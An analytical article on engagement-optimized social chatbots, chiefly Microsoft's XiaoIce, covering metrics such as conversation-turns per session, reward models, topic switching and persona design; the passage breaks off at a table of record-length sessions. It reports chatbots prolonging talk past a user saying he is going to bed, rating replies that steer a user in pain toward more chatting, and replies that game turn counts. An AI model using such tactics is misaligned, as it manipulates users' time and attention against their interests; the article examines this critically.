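# Chatbots Built to Keep People Talking: From XiaoIce to Companion Apps

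## Social chatbots and the measurement of engagement

A social chatbot is a program made for open-ended conversation and company rather than for completing a task. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, which its developers describe as the first widely deployed social chatbot, in China in May 2014. Companion apps such as Replika, Chai and Character.AI now offer a continuing relationship with a chatbot that keeps a fixed persona, meaning a name, an age, a temperament, a style of speech and often a backstory. The companies behind these products can see how long people talk and whether they come back. Some have used this data to decide what the chatbot should be like, and some to train it. The data measures engagement, which is how much people use a product, by length, frequency or persistence of use, regardless of its value to them.

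For most software that takes requests in ordinary language, a short conversation is a good sign. Someone who asks a search engine for a bank's opening hours wants only the answer. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018) expected one turn (a user's message and the reply to it) from a web search, one to three from a personal assistant such as Siri, three to seven from a system that handles customer service or travel planning, and ten or more from a social chatbot. All three worked at Microsoft, and they used XiaoIce to show how a chatbot could reach the higher figure. In one exchange, a user asks XiaoIce what time it is. Though it has the answer, the chatbot first sends a related remark, gives the time only at the end, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip. This would be a fault in an assistant, but Shum and colleagues present it as good design because they hold that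 a social chatbot exists to meet needs for affection and belonging, and that people whose needs it meets will keep talking.

### From ELIZA to language models

The standard for early chatbots was the Turing test, which a program passes if a judge takes it for a human. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in 1966. It searched the user's sentences for patterns and turned them into questions, like a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's words back. It did not understand the conversation, yet many of its first users believed a person was answering them. Kenneth Colby's PARRY (1972) imitated a paranoid person and gave hostile replies when its internal value for anger was high. Richard Wallace's ALICE (1995) let other people write their own scripts, and it won the Loebner Prize for the most human-like program three times between 2000 and 2004. The Turing test did not measure whether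 a program could keep someone company for weeks, and Shum and colleagues note that chatbots of ALICE's type could not sustain a long dialogue.

From the 1990s, much of the research focused on systems that completed tasks, such as reserving airline tickets, and Apple's Siri brought the personal assistant to the mass market in 2011. XiaoIce returned to small talk with a new definition of success. Its early versions looked up replies in a store of online conversations between people, and later versions also composed new sentences with a neural network. Today's companion apps use large language models, which compose their replies word by word. Chai's engineers started from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that training on ordinary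 conversation had made the model bland.

### How many people use them

The best-sourced figures for adults come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In the survey, 4% said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. About half used chatbots at all, and 3% used Character.AI. Younger adults are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support, with 1 in 5 of those under 30 saying they do so (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

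Other surveys report much higher figures, mostly because they ask about a broader range of use. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in May 2026 said yes to "Have you ever used AI companion apps?", but only 8% called themselves frequent users. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts the figure at 27% of US adult internet users, including anyone with significant emotional or social interactions with a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

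The polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital interviewed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had at some time used AI as company or as a friend, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, though the researchers did not choose respondents at random in 14 of the countries. A 2025 survey of about 1,000 American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, summarised in Finansavisen's *Tyr til AI for vennskap og støtte* (2025), found that more than 70% had tried an AI companion and half used one regularly. Trying a companion is therefore common among teenagers, though it is still rare for American adults to go to a chatbot for company.

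### What the companies count

Most of the measures start from the session, one continuous stretch of conversation. If a session C contains N turns, its length |C| is N. Chai's mean conversation length (MCL) is the sum of these lengths over all sessions, divided by the number of sessions:

MCL = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₙ|) / n

Microsoft's conversation-turns per session (CPS) is calculated the same way as Chai's measure, as long as each user message gets one reply. Chai compared versions of its chatbot over about twelve hours, whereas Microsoft averaged CPS over one to six months. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) argue that the longer period makes the measure harder to game. They point out that a chatbot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong the current conversation, but few people will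 want to talk to it again.

That argument needs a second measure, because an average over sessions leaves out people who have given up on the chatbot instead of counting them as zeros. Zhou and colleagues therefore paired CPS with the number of active users. This normally means the number of different people who use a product in a given period, but they equate active users with subscribed users, a looser count that may include people who no longer use the chatbot.

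Day-30 retention is the share of new users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Irvine and colleagues write that commercial operators will often want to raise this measure, but that it is expensive to obtain because a company has to keep the same group of users on the same version for thirty days. Two quicker measures apply to single replies. The retry rate is the share of replies that users ask the chatbot to generate again. The Chai app also asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and the company computes the share of rated replies that reach a chosen number of stars.

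A hypothetical user shows how far these measures can diverge. Maya opens a companion app for the first time on a Monday. Her chats are short until Friday, when she cannot sleep after a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot keeps mixing up what she has told it, so she regenerates reply after reply and stops at three in the morning.

| Day | Sessions | Messages | Replies regenerated | Stars given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
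| Monday | 1 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 6 | 0 | – |
| Wednesday | 1 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Thursday | 1 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Friday | 1 | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| Saturday | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Sunday | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Maya averages 20 messages per session (120 over six sessions), well into the range that Shum and colleagues expected of a social chatbot. Without Friday's session, her average would be 8. Measured by session length, her worst evening is by far the chatbot's best, but that evening's 25% retry rate and one-star rating suggest it went badly. She counts as lost under day-5 retention (Saturday) and as present under day-6 retention.

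Small changes to the story would move Maya's average in odd directions. If the chatbot had kept its facts straight and she had gone to bed after ten messages, her average would have fallen to about 8. It would have risen to 23 if she had deleted the app in disgust on Friday night, because she would not have had Sunday's short chat. The average also depends on how the company defines a session. If a session ends after half an hour of silence and Maya had paused for forty minutes on Friday, the same 120 messages would count as seven sessions, with an average of 17.

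Among real users, a larger gain in conversation length doesn't always come with a larger gain in retention either. In a thirty-day experiment at Chai, one version of the chatbot lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised day-30 retention by 12.1%, while another lengthened them by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%.

### From a measure to a change in the chatbot

That experiment was an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares what they do. Random assignment matters because people who choose a new version may be keener to begin with. Irvine and colleagues also compared versions only within the same test, since the mix of users on the app changed with the hour and the season. An A/B test can show that a version made people stay longer, but not why. A chatbot with better jokes and one with a more frustrating memory can both lengthen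 conversations.

To shape individual replies, engineers need a reward, a number that they train or select a system to maximize. The simplest reward is 1 if the user answers the chatbot's last message and 0 if not. This is a one-turn reward because it depends only on the user's next action. A multi-turn objective, such as the expected CPS that Microsoft set for XiaoIce, covers a whole conversation or a longer period of use. The two can conflict. For example, the bland counter-question that Zhou and colleagues warn about would earn a one-turn reward each time a user answered it, but would still drive people away over a month.

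Nobody knows the reward of a reply before the user has reacted to it. A reward model fills the gap with a prediction. It is a second model, often much smaller than the chatbot, that learns from past conversations and then estimates, for a candidate reply r,

R(r) = P(the user's reaction is the desired one | r and the conversation so far).

User behavior can enter a system at four places:

1. **The team's choice of features.** People read the measures and decide what to build, keep or drop, including the persona. Zhou and colleagues describe a process of trial and error in which XiaoIce gained 230 skills, nearly one a week.
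2. **The labels for training data.** The company turns what users did into marks on past replies, such as "the user wrote back" or "the user asked for another version". Chai built its reward models on labels of this sort.
3. **The selection among candidate replies.** The chatbot drafts several replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the winner. With N drafts, engineers call this best-of-N selection. It leaves the chatbot's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, as they were.
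4. **The updating of model weights.** A training algorithm changes the weights so that replies with a high reward become more likely. Irvine and colleagues named one such algorithm, proximal policy optimization, as a possible later step and did not use it.

Labels affect users only once a reward model or a training run uses them, so a single product can appear on this list more than once. The entries also differ in how much control the company keeps. When a team adds a feature, the person who proposed it can be asked why. A reward model may learn to score highly a habit that nobody proposed, such as ending each message with a question, because people tended to answer. Under best-of-N selection, that habit can spread only as far as the chatbot's own drafts allow, and engineers can restore the old chatbot by removing the reward model. Weight updates can make the chatbot often write things that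 the original model hardly ever wrote, and the only sure way to undo them is to restore an earlier copy.

### Attachment, heavy use and dependence

When inferring how people feel from engagement figures, it is easy to confuse attachment, heavy use and dependence. Attachment is an emotional bond in which the user values the chatbot's company and would miss it. Heavy use means many hours or messages. Dependence is use that a person finds hard to reduce or relies on emotionally, and that harms other parts of life, such as sleep, work or friendships. Someone who writes long fantasy stories with a chatbot every weekend may be a heavy user with no attachment to it. Someone else may exchange only ten messages a day but have stopped confiding in other people.

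Surveys mostly measure attachment. Elon University's researchers surveyed 1,000 people who use AI for social or emotional purposes. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ازدياد شعبية «رفقاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في أميركا*, 31% considered the chatbot a friend and 37% agreed that losing it would feel like a personal loss, but 36% would not miss it at all if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. Feeling a loss doesn't prove dependence, since people would also miss a good neighbour. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) also reports that, in Gallup's study, young people in most countries most often gave their AI companionship a medium rating.

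Researchers sometimes fail to separate heavy use from dependence. NDTV's *More Connected, More Lonely?* describes an index of "digital attachment" that Gallup built for the same study, which covers devices in general. It combines time spent on a favourite platform, how often a person is online in bed at night, and how lost the person feels without a phone. The first two measure heavy use, and only the last measures a feeling. Showing dependence requires evidence of harm or of failed attempts to stop, which researchers collect with questionnaires. A company's logs seldom contain this evidence. Day-30 retention, for example, counts a person who looks forward to the conversation the same way as a person who has been trying to quit.

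## XiaoIce: how conversation length became the design objective

Microsoft's team needed a way to tell whether XiaoIce was improving. A ticket-booking system succeeds when it books the ticket, but small talk has no such end point. Shum and colleagues therefore measured success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), treating a higher CPS as a sign of better engagement. Two of them, Heung-Yeung Shum and Di Li, also worked on the fuller engineering account by Zhou and colleagues, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2020. In that account, the whole system is meant to maximize expected CPS.

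Long conversations also had commercial uses. Shum and colleagues describe a user who mentioned being hungry to Rinna, the Japanese version of XiaoIce. Rinna chatted about biscuits for a few turns until the user wanted a particular kind, and only then prompted the user to ask for a grocery store's coupon. According to the paper, a much larger share of people acted on Rinna's coupons than on those from coupon sites or advertising campaigns. Conversations also supplied training data for the next version of the chatbot. Both papers present these uses as benefits of having engaged users, and justify CPS by the emotional bond.

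### Conversation as a series of decisions

Zhou and colleagues describe a chat as a Markov decision process, the standard model for making a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. At each turn, the state s consists of what both sides have said and what the software has inferred about the user. A policy π maps the state to the chatbot's action, a = π(s). The user's response then gives the chatbot a reward and a new state, and this repeats until the conversation ends.

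An action can be a single reply or a skill, such as Music Chat or Ticket Booking, that picks the replies for several turns. In reinforcement learning, such a longer action is called an option. In one published conversation, a 25-year-old salesman tells XiaoIce that he is nervous about singing in a company competition. General Chat handles the opening, and Music Chat takes over as the talk turns to music and a singer called Ashin. A third skill sends him one of Ashin's songs, and a fourth offers to remind him when concert tickets go on sale. The top level of the policy has to choose a skill only a few times in such a conversation.

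The paper says that the reward comes from user responses and that expected CPS is the total to maximize, but it gives no formula for the reward of one turn. The simplest formula that fits is one point for each message from the user. A session of N turns then earns N points, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total:

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N] = E[N] = expected CPS

This formula counts a complaint the same as a thank-you. It also covers only one session, so whether the person comes back the next day doesn't affect the total. Zhou and colleagues say they want long-term engagement, but they account for the long term only in how they measure CPS.

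The team also used the decision process to describe trial and error. A system can exploit, which means repeating what already works with current users, or explore, which means trying something whose effect nobody knows yet. XiaoIce was exploring when it brought up Ashin, a new subject, and the salesman's answers showed whether he liked it. The engineers thought about new skills in the same way.

### Can averaging over months stop gaming?

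A chatbot can raise a measure such as CPS with replies that have no content but call for an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) reports a simulated dialogue in which two chatbots got stuck after three turns and kept exchanging dull complaints such as "You don't know what you are saying". With no human to lose patience and end it, such a loop can outlast any real conversation and so score higher on a count of turns.

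Zhou and colleagues defend CPS on the grounds that real people give up on a chatbot that gives bland replies. Because they average CPS over months, they argue that such replies would lower both CPS and the number of active users.

The number of active users would probably fall, but CPS might not, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 100 people try each of two chatbots. With the ordinary one, everybody has one 10-turn session a week for four weeks. The other stalls with empty questions, which stretches every session to 14 turns, but 80 of its users never return after the first week.

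| | Ordinary chatbot | Stalling chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in four weeks | 400 | 160 |
| Turns in four weeks | 4,000 | 2,240 |
| CPS, first week | 10 | 14 |
| CPS, all four weeks | 10 | 14 |
| Turns per person who started | 40 | 22.4 |
| People active in week four | 100 | 20 |

The stalling chatbot wins on CPS however long the team measures, because people who have left have no sessions to average. Even if the remaining 20 users grew tired of it and wrote only 4 turns per session from the second week on, its CPS over the four weeks would be 10.25, still slightly ahead. Measuring for longer does expose tricks that stop working on people who keep coming back. To detect that users are leaving, a team has to track how many are still active or divide the turns by the number of people who started. Zhou and colleagues publish a total of active users, but it isn't a reliable way to detect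 this because it counts subscribers. Their tests also didn't all last a month, and they credit one change to the reply engine with a gain in "expected CPS" after two weeks.

Data from Zo, a sister product, allows a better test than invented numbers. Microsoft built Zo on XiaoIce's technology for North America and ran it from 2016 to 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) examined the complete logs of 2,000 Zo users. Several judges read each person's log and agreed on that person's main motive for using Zo. A session ended when the user had been silent for 30 minutes. The table shows some of the resulting groups. Friendship is a subgroup of companionship, and the girlfriend group belongs to a wider category of sexual or romantic use.

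| Main motive | Sessions per user | Exchanges per session |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the chatbot | 3.4 | 21.1 |
| Playing games and using other skills | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Trolling | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| Companionship | 8.8 | 18.5 |
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| Treating Zo as a girlfriend | 10.2 | 40.4 |

People who were only testing Zo look more engaged than people who came for company if engagement is measured by exchanges per session, but they came back less than half as often. Trolls, who tried to make Zo say something offensive that they could post online, also had slightly more exchanges per session than the companionship group. The friendship and girlfriend groups had long sessions and also returned often.

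Among the heaviest users, long sessions and frequent sessions mostly did not go together. The tenth of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than the rest, and the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. Brinkman and Grudin ask whether a chatbot should encourage long conversations if that could shorten the relationship, and they say their correlational data can't settle the question. Part of the pattern may be a statistical effect, because a person with two sessions needs only one very long session to reach the top tenth for average length, while a person with fifty would need many. The logs therefore don't show that long conversations drive people away. Session length is still a poor guide to who will return, and the defense of CPS depends on longer sessions going along with more return visits.

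The second part of the defense concerns skills that complete tasks, such as giving a weather report or playing a song. These exchanges end quickly and lower CPS, but Zhou and colleagues argue that they make XiaoIce more trustworthy and strengthen its bond with users in the long run. Zo's team believed the same and released a new skill every week. In Zo's logs, the people who came mainly for skills had the shortest sessions and returned least often, and users with other motives were sometimes annoyed when a skill started. Brinkman and Grudin warn against concluding that the skills caused this, since people who didn't much care for Zo may have drifted toward its games. Still, the people who came mainly for skills did not show the expected long-term gain.

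Researchers can also ask users directly whether longer conversations are better. The Alexa Prize, a competition Amazon started in 2017 for chatbots that can talk about a range of subjects, collected ratings from users. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018) compared the competing chatbots and found a correlation of 0.575 between a chatbot's average conversation length and its ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the chatbots in the same order. The correlation was higher, at 0.707, for the average length of a stretch on a single topic.

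The connection was much weaker among conversations with a single chatbot. *Sounding Board* (2018), which describes the winner of the first competition, reports a correlation of only 0.14 between a conversation's length and its rating. It notes that turns spent repairing misunderstandings add length but may spoil the conversation. A later team, in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), suspected that its users became dissatisfied once the chatbot's limited content ran out. CPS may therefore be a fair way to rank whole chatbots, as Zhou and colleagues did when they compared XiaoIce with other systems. It is a much worse way to judge a single conversation, and the engine mostly made choices within single conversations.

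### How the engine chose what to say

XiaoIce's dialogue manager first picks a skill. Text normally goes to Core Chat, the engine for open conversation, and pictures and videos go to Image Commenting. Other skills need a trigger, such as a command ("XiaoIce, what is the weather today"), a photograph of food or an extremely unhappy message. If several skills respond at once, the manager chooses one based on their confidence scores, their preset priorities and the session's context. It tends to let a running skill finish, because frequent switching would make the conversation jumpy.

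Within Core Chat, a component called the topic manager checks at every turn whether to change the subject. Its classifier, a set of decision trees, looks for three kinds of trouble:

- Core Chat has found no valid reply and has fallen back on a stock line.
- The reply merely repeats the user's words or contains nothing new.
- The user's messages are getting bland, such as "OK", "I see" or "go on".

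When the classifier triggers a change of topic, a second model ranks candidates from a database of popular internet topics. Topics rank higher if they are related to the conversation, fresh, popular, close to the user's known interests, and often accepted by XiaoIce's users in the past. The engineers trained both models on 50,000 sessions in which people had marked the topics by hand.

In a one-month A/B test, the topic manager raised the expected CPS of Core Chat by 0.5, though Zhou and colleagues give no margin of error. Half a turn is small compared with the rise in XiaoIce's average from 5 turns in its first version to 23 in its fourth, but across a large user base it would add up to many extra messages.

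The paper uses the salesman's conversation to illustrate the topic manager. He shows little interest in Ashin and writes "Ah! Boring". XiaoIce gives him a virtual hug and recommends a good night's sleep, and in his tenth message he says he is going to bed. XiaoIce tells him to go ahead, then adds that it will see its idol in its dreams. He asks whether it likes Ashin that much, and soon XiaoIce is offering him the song. He sends nine more messages after saying he is going to bed, which almost doubles the length of the session. He seems to have enjoyed it, since he calls the song touching and saves it. But the classifier has no features that distinguish boredom from tiredness, and the paper lists "I am going to bed" as one of the signs that he was about to end the conversation and presents the new topic as the right response to them.

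Before Core Chat looks for a reply, another component prepares the message. It first fills in what the user left out: when the salesman writes that he neither likes nor dislikes "him", the software replaces the pronoun with Ashin's name. It then builds two lists of labels, which Zhou and colleagues call empathy vectors. The first, e_Q, describes the user: the topic, the intent (one of 11 types, such as a greeting or a request), the mood, the opinion and, if XiaoIce knows the account, a stored profile with age, gender, interests, occupation and personality. The second, e_R, describes the reply that XiaoIce ought to give, including the traits of its persona. With the rewritten message Q_c and the context C, they make up the state:

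s = (Q_c, C, e_Q, e_R)

Empathy in this system therefore consists of matching labels. Learned classifiers label the user, but hand-written rules of thumb determine the mood and opinion of the reply, for example by keeping to the same topic and answering positively. This component did not significantly change CPS in its own A/B test, though the number of users grew.

Core Chat then collects candidate replies from three sources. It searches a database of past conversations for up to 400 replies to similar messages. A neural network generates up to 20 more. Core Chat also retrieves up to 400 sentences from public lectures and news, using a map of related subjects to widen the search, so that a question about Beijing can turn up a sentence about the Great Wall. A ranking model scores all the candidates on how well they fit the last message, the whole conversation and the labels in e_R. For replies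 from the database, it also checks how closely the message they originally answered matches the new one. XiaoIce then picks at random from the candidates that score above a threshold, so it does not always give the same answer.

When no candidate response is good enough, XiaoIce uses a line that an editor wrote in advance. Zhou and colleagues advise against "I don't know" and prefer "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" because it keeps the conversation going. That line has the same form as the bland counter-question that their averaging is supposed to guard against. The topic manager limits the damage, because a stock line can trigger a change of subject.

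### Labels for ending, continuing and driving a conversation

The ranking model had to learn from examples which replies deserve a high score. The team gave it pairs of messages and replies, each with a mark from 0 to 2:

- **0:** the reply lacks empathy or has little to do with the message, and will probably end the conversation.
- **1:** the reply is acceptable and relevant, and will probably keep the conversation going.
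- **2:** the reply is empathetic, fits the persona and delights the user, and will probably drive the conversation.

The paper prints several examples in Chinese with English translations, among them these:

| The user writes | Marked 0 | Marked 1 | Marked 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a pain in my stomach. | Exercise is good for your health. | Have you been drinking hot water? | Come and talk to me, just distract yourself. |
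| I feel so stupid. | The elephant has a high IQ. | Learn more and improve yourself. | That is what lots of smart people say about themselves. |
| I did not pass the exam. | It depends on whom you compare against. | Don't worry, try it next time. | At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass. |

The row about stomach pain shows what the scale rewards. Hot water is a common home remedy in China, so the middle reply is a question a relative might ask. It is relevant and invites an answer. The reply that scores higher gives no advice about the pain and recommends more conversation with XiaoIce. That is a harmless and even kind distraction from a mild ache. But the scale doesn't measure whether a reply helps, so it can't distinguish a mild ache from appendicitis. A reply that sent the user to a doctor would be useful but might well end the conversation.

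The other two rows are less worrying. Their top replies are wittier and warmer than the alternatives, and neither mentions talking to XiaoIce. No reply marked 2 in the table is a question, so the marks don't just reward questions. In most cases, someone who wanted a pleasant chatbot would probably choose the same reply as someone who wanted a long conversation. But the scale combines both aims in one number, so it gives the ranking model no guidance for cases where they conflict.

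The marks for text were also predictions. Labelers read a message and a reply, and judged whether the reply was likely to end, continue or drive the conversation. For one experiment, the team trained the ranker on 50,000 hand-labeled dialogues. CPS therefore shaped Core Chat through the labelers' ideas about what keeps people talking, which may have been wrong.

Three judges used the same scale to mark replies from different versions of the engine in a set of test dialogues. When the engine could only retrieve stored replies, 35.0% of its answers got a 0 and 22.1% got a 2. After the team added the neural network, the figures were 23.1% and 32.3%. The neural network alone did far worse, with 66.6% of its replies marked 0. It helped by covering subjects for which the database had nothing suitable. In the two-week A/B test, the neural network and the lecture-and-news search together raised Core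 Chat's expected CPS by 0.5, the same gain as the topic manager's.

### How past conversations fed later ones

The training set for comments on pictures had 28 million images with six rated comments each. These 168 million comments were far too many to rate by hand, so the team computed the ratings automatically from XiaoIce's logs, based on how many times users had followed up on a comment. Comments rated 1 or 2 came from the skill's database, and randomly drawn comments were rated 0.

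The definitions of the ratings didn't change, so a 2 was still supposed to mean an empathetic comment, but a count of follow-ups can't detect empathy. In one example, a photograph shows someone pretending to prop up the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The comment "Leaning tower of Pisa" is rated 1, and "Should I help hold it?" is rated 2. People presumably answered the joke because they liked it, but they might also answer an insult or correct a comment that got the picture wrong. In an A/B test, Image Commenting doubled the expected CPS of dialogues with images. The test covered the whole skill, so it doesn't show how much the automatic ratings contributed.

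Core Chat had a less direct connection to past behavior. Its database began with exchanges between people on social networks and forums. After the launch, the team added conversations between XiaoIce and its users, more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. Zhou and colleagues report that 70% of XiaoIce's replies by then came from its own past conversations. This makes a feedback loop possible:

1. A user writes a message, and the engine finds old replies to similar messages.
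2. The ranking model, which has learned to prefer replies that drive conversation, discards the low scorers, and XiaoIce sends one of the others.
3. The log pairs that reply with the new message. If the pair passes the team's filters, it enters the database.
4. The engine can now find the reply through the new message as well as the old one.

A reply that the ranking model scores highly is paired with more and more messages, while a low-scoring reply does not spread. Suppose that a fifth of the stored replies to messages expressing loneliness urge the user to keep talking, and that the ranking model makes each of them twice as likely to be sent as any other reply. If the team refilled the database every month with only that month's conversations, the share would rise from 20% to 33% after one month, 50% after two and 67% after three. XiaoIce's team kept older pairs, so any such change would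 have been slower.

Long sessions have a similar effect. A 100-turn conversation can add a hundred pairs to the database, while a five-turn conversation can add only five. Subjects and users that produce long conversations are therefore overrepresented, even if the ranking model has no preference. The neural network was trained on the same database, so patterns that became common in the stored replies could also appear in the replies it generated.

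Filters worked against the loop by removing inappropriate content and pairs that did not suit the persona, as did the random choice at the end, which allowed other acceptable replies to be selected. Brinkman and Grudin describe how Zo's editors went further, repeatedly pruning its index of more than 80 million pairs to remove those that contradicted Zo's fixed tastes, and boosting those that supported them. XiaoIce's design made the loop possible, but Zhou and colleagues do not report whether its own replies changed as the share of recycled conversation grew.

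### Hand-written rules and an unproven framework

In the engine that the XiaoIce paper describes, programmers wrote many of the triggers that start a skill and the policies that run most skills. The neural network learned to imitate conversations in the database, and the ranking model for text learned from human ratings. None of these parts adjusted itself to increase CPS. Readers can easily conclude that an algorithm trained the chatbot to prolong conversations, because the abstract presents social chat as a decision process and says that the team optimized XiaoIce for expected CPS, which is how a researcher would describe reinforcement learning.

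The team used CPS and the number of active users in A/B tests to judge whether a new component was an improvement. But Zhou and colleagues found that a single skill was unlikely to change CPS noticeably, so for most of the 230 skills they tracked how many people used each one and how often it was triggered, and retired some that did poorly. Hand-written rules were useful to the team because they made the chatbot's behavior more predictable.

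*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* had already presented the alternative in 2016, a chatbot trained on long-term rewards, although its developers designed those rewards themselves instead of taking them from users. XiaoIce had users, but its team did not train the system as a whole in this way. Zhou and colleagues write in their conclusion that the value of a unified framework "remains to be proved". They say they could have optimized the components together with reinforcement learning if they had been able to model the intrinsic rewards that lead people to converse.

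## XiaoIce: the persona, its users and the limits set on use

Zhou and colleagues describe how the team designed XiaoIce's persona for WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. The team collected millions of people's conversations with each other and labeled each person's persona as "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied others or made improper requests. Most of the desired group were young women. The team therefore made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate, has a good sense of humor, and knows a great deal without showing off.

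The labels support only part of this design. They marked people who were not abusive, and someone can be civil without being affectionate or 18. Zhou and colleagues also don't report the share of young women among everyone they studied. If young women made up 60% of the whole sample and were no more polite than anyone else, they would still make up 60% of the desired group. The team's stated goal, a companion with which users form long-term emotional connections, is a clearer source of the warmth.

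XiaoIce's age varied slightly. Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016) describes a July 2014 newspaper interview in which it was 17, while Shum and colleagues give its age as 19. When a user asked whether it had also been 18 the year before, XiaoIce answered that it had wished to stay 18 forever. Its internal profile listed its occupation as "AI chatbot". Microsoft designed separate personas for other regions, including Rinna and Zo. Rinna became a celebrity and appeared as itself in a Japanese television drama in 2016.

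XiaoIce's teenage persona drew criticism because many of its users were adults who wanted to talk about love. Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) says that Microsoft never explained why a virtual teenager should be giving them romantic advice.

### One user over 71 sessions

To show how an emotional connection forms, Zhou and colleagues print excerpts from one man's conversations with XiaoIce over about two months. In the first session, he tests it by asking whether it is human, and XiaoIce tells him he will find out if they chat more. When he asks if it is actually a chatbot, it replies "So what?" and promises not to be indifferent to him.

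Within two weeks, in session 6, the user is discussing a Japanese manga and is delighted that XiaoIce can discuss the plot. By session 20, four weeks in, XiaoIce has a nickname for him. He asks it what kind of boys girls like and whether it has ever been in love, which it calls its little secret. In session 42, he notices that it always answers within seconds. XiaoIce says it would do anything for him, and he replies that he has never felt this way before. Two weeks later, in session 71, a woman has just turned him down. XiaoIce says that someone rejected it today too, calls him smart and handsome, and tells him there is always a next time. According to the paper, by then he preferred XiaoIce whenever he needed someone to talk to.

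The session numbers show that he averaged five sessions a week in the first four weeks, about seven in the next three and more than fourteen in the last two. Yet the excerpts stay short, with four to six messages from him in each. If they are complete sessions, his attachment showed only in how often he came back, which CPS would not have measured.

Zhou and colleagues present this user as a success, but they chose him as an illustration and don't report how many users had a similar experience. The excerpts also don't show whether he had friends he could have told about the rejection. He may have been lonely and found some comfort in XiaoIce, or he may have stopped looking for comfort elsewhere.

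### Results by generation

Microsoft released six generations of XiaoIce between 2014 and 2018. The table gives their average CPS, number of active users and some of the features that Zhou and colleagues credit most for the growth.

| Generation | Launch | CPS | Active users | Some of the new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Text chat from stored replies |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | Use on several platforms |
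| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images and voice |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Chats specialized in music and film |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Voice calls in which both sides can talk at once, neural network for replies |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | Empathy module, control of smart devices |

CPS stopped rising in 2016, while the number of users more than quadrupled over the next two years. Zhou and colleagues say that better conversation kept CPS up even as they added more of the task skills that shorten sessions. That explanation is plausible, but comparing successive averages can't confirm it, because XiaoIce's users changed along with the software when it entered India and Indonesia with the fifth generation.

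The user totals are also hard to interpret, partly because they count subscribers. From 2015, XiaoIce's technology also powered characters for other companies, with more than 60,000 official accounts, including customer service for the convenience-store chain Lawson. If the totals include people who used these accounts, some of the growth came from wider distribution and is weak evidence of how much people liked talking to XiaoIce.

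Zhou and colleagues compare XiaoIce's CPS of 23 with 1 to 3 for personal assistants, 14.6 for the latest chatbots in Amazon's Alexa competition, and 9 for conversations between people. On this basis, they claim in their abstract that XiaoIce does better than other chatbots "and even human conversations".

The comparison with assistants is the weakest because assistants are built to be brief. The Alexa chatbots had the same purpose as XiaoIce, but they talked through a smart speaker with people trying out a competition entry, while XiaoIce mostly exchanged short text messages with people who had added it to their contacts. Such differences can change the average a lot, as the gap between Zo's game players and its girlfriend group showed.

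The figure for human conversations comes from Microsoft's own user study, which the paper doesn't describe. Even if the figure is accurate, a shorter conversation between two people isn't necessarily worse, since friends may exchange nine messages to arrange dinner and then talk for three hours in person.

### What CPS missed about the empathy module

According to Zhou and colleagues, the most important feature of XiaoIce's sixth generation was the module that labels the user's mood and intent and sets the tone of the reply. They tested it on users of Weibo, a Chinese social network. The number of conversation turns per session (CPS) did not change significantly, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

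The amount of conversation that a chatbot has is the product of three numbers:

total turns = people × sessions per person × turns per session

CPS is only the last of these. On Weibo, the first rose tenfold while CPS hardly changed. A team that judged new features by CPS alone would have seen no benefit and might have dropped the feature it came to regard as its best. CPS can also stay level while individual conversations change. If existing users started talking for longer while newcomers had short first chats, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

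It is less certain that the module caused the growth. Zhou and colleagues call this an A/B test, but their published figures compare the start and end of the period, not users with and without the module. A promotion on Weibo, or users recommending XiaoIce to their friends, could also have raised the total. To isolate the module's effect, they would have needed to report how many people in each group were still talking to XiaoIce at the end.

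### The longest sessions and the rules against them

Both papers list the longest single conversations the team found in its logs. The team checked with the users that they were real people, not bots.

| Chatbot | Length | Turns | Average time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce, text | 29 hours 33 minutes | 7,151 | 15 seconds |
| Zo, text | 23 hours 43 minutes | 2,791 | 31 seconds |
| Rinna, text | 17 hours 7 minutes | 2,418 | 25 seconds |
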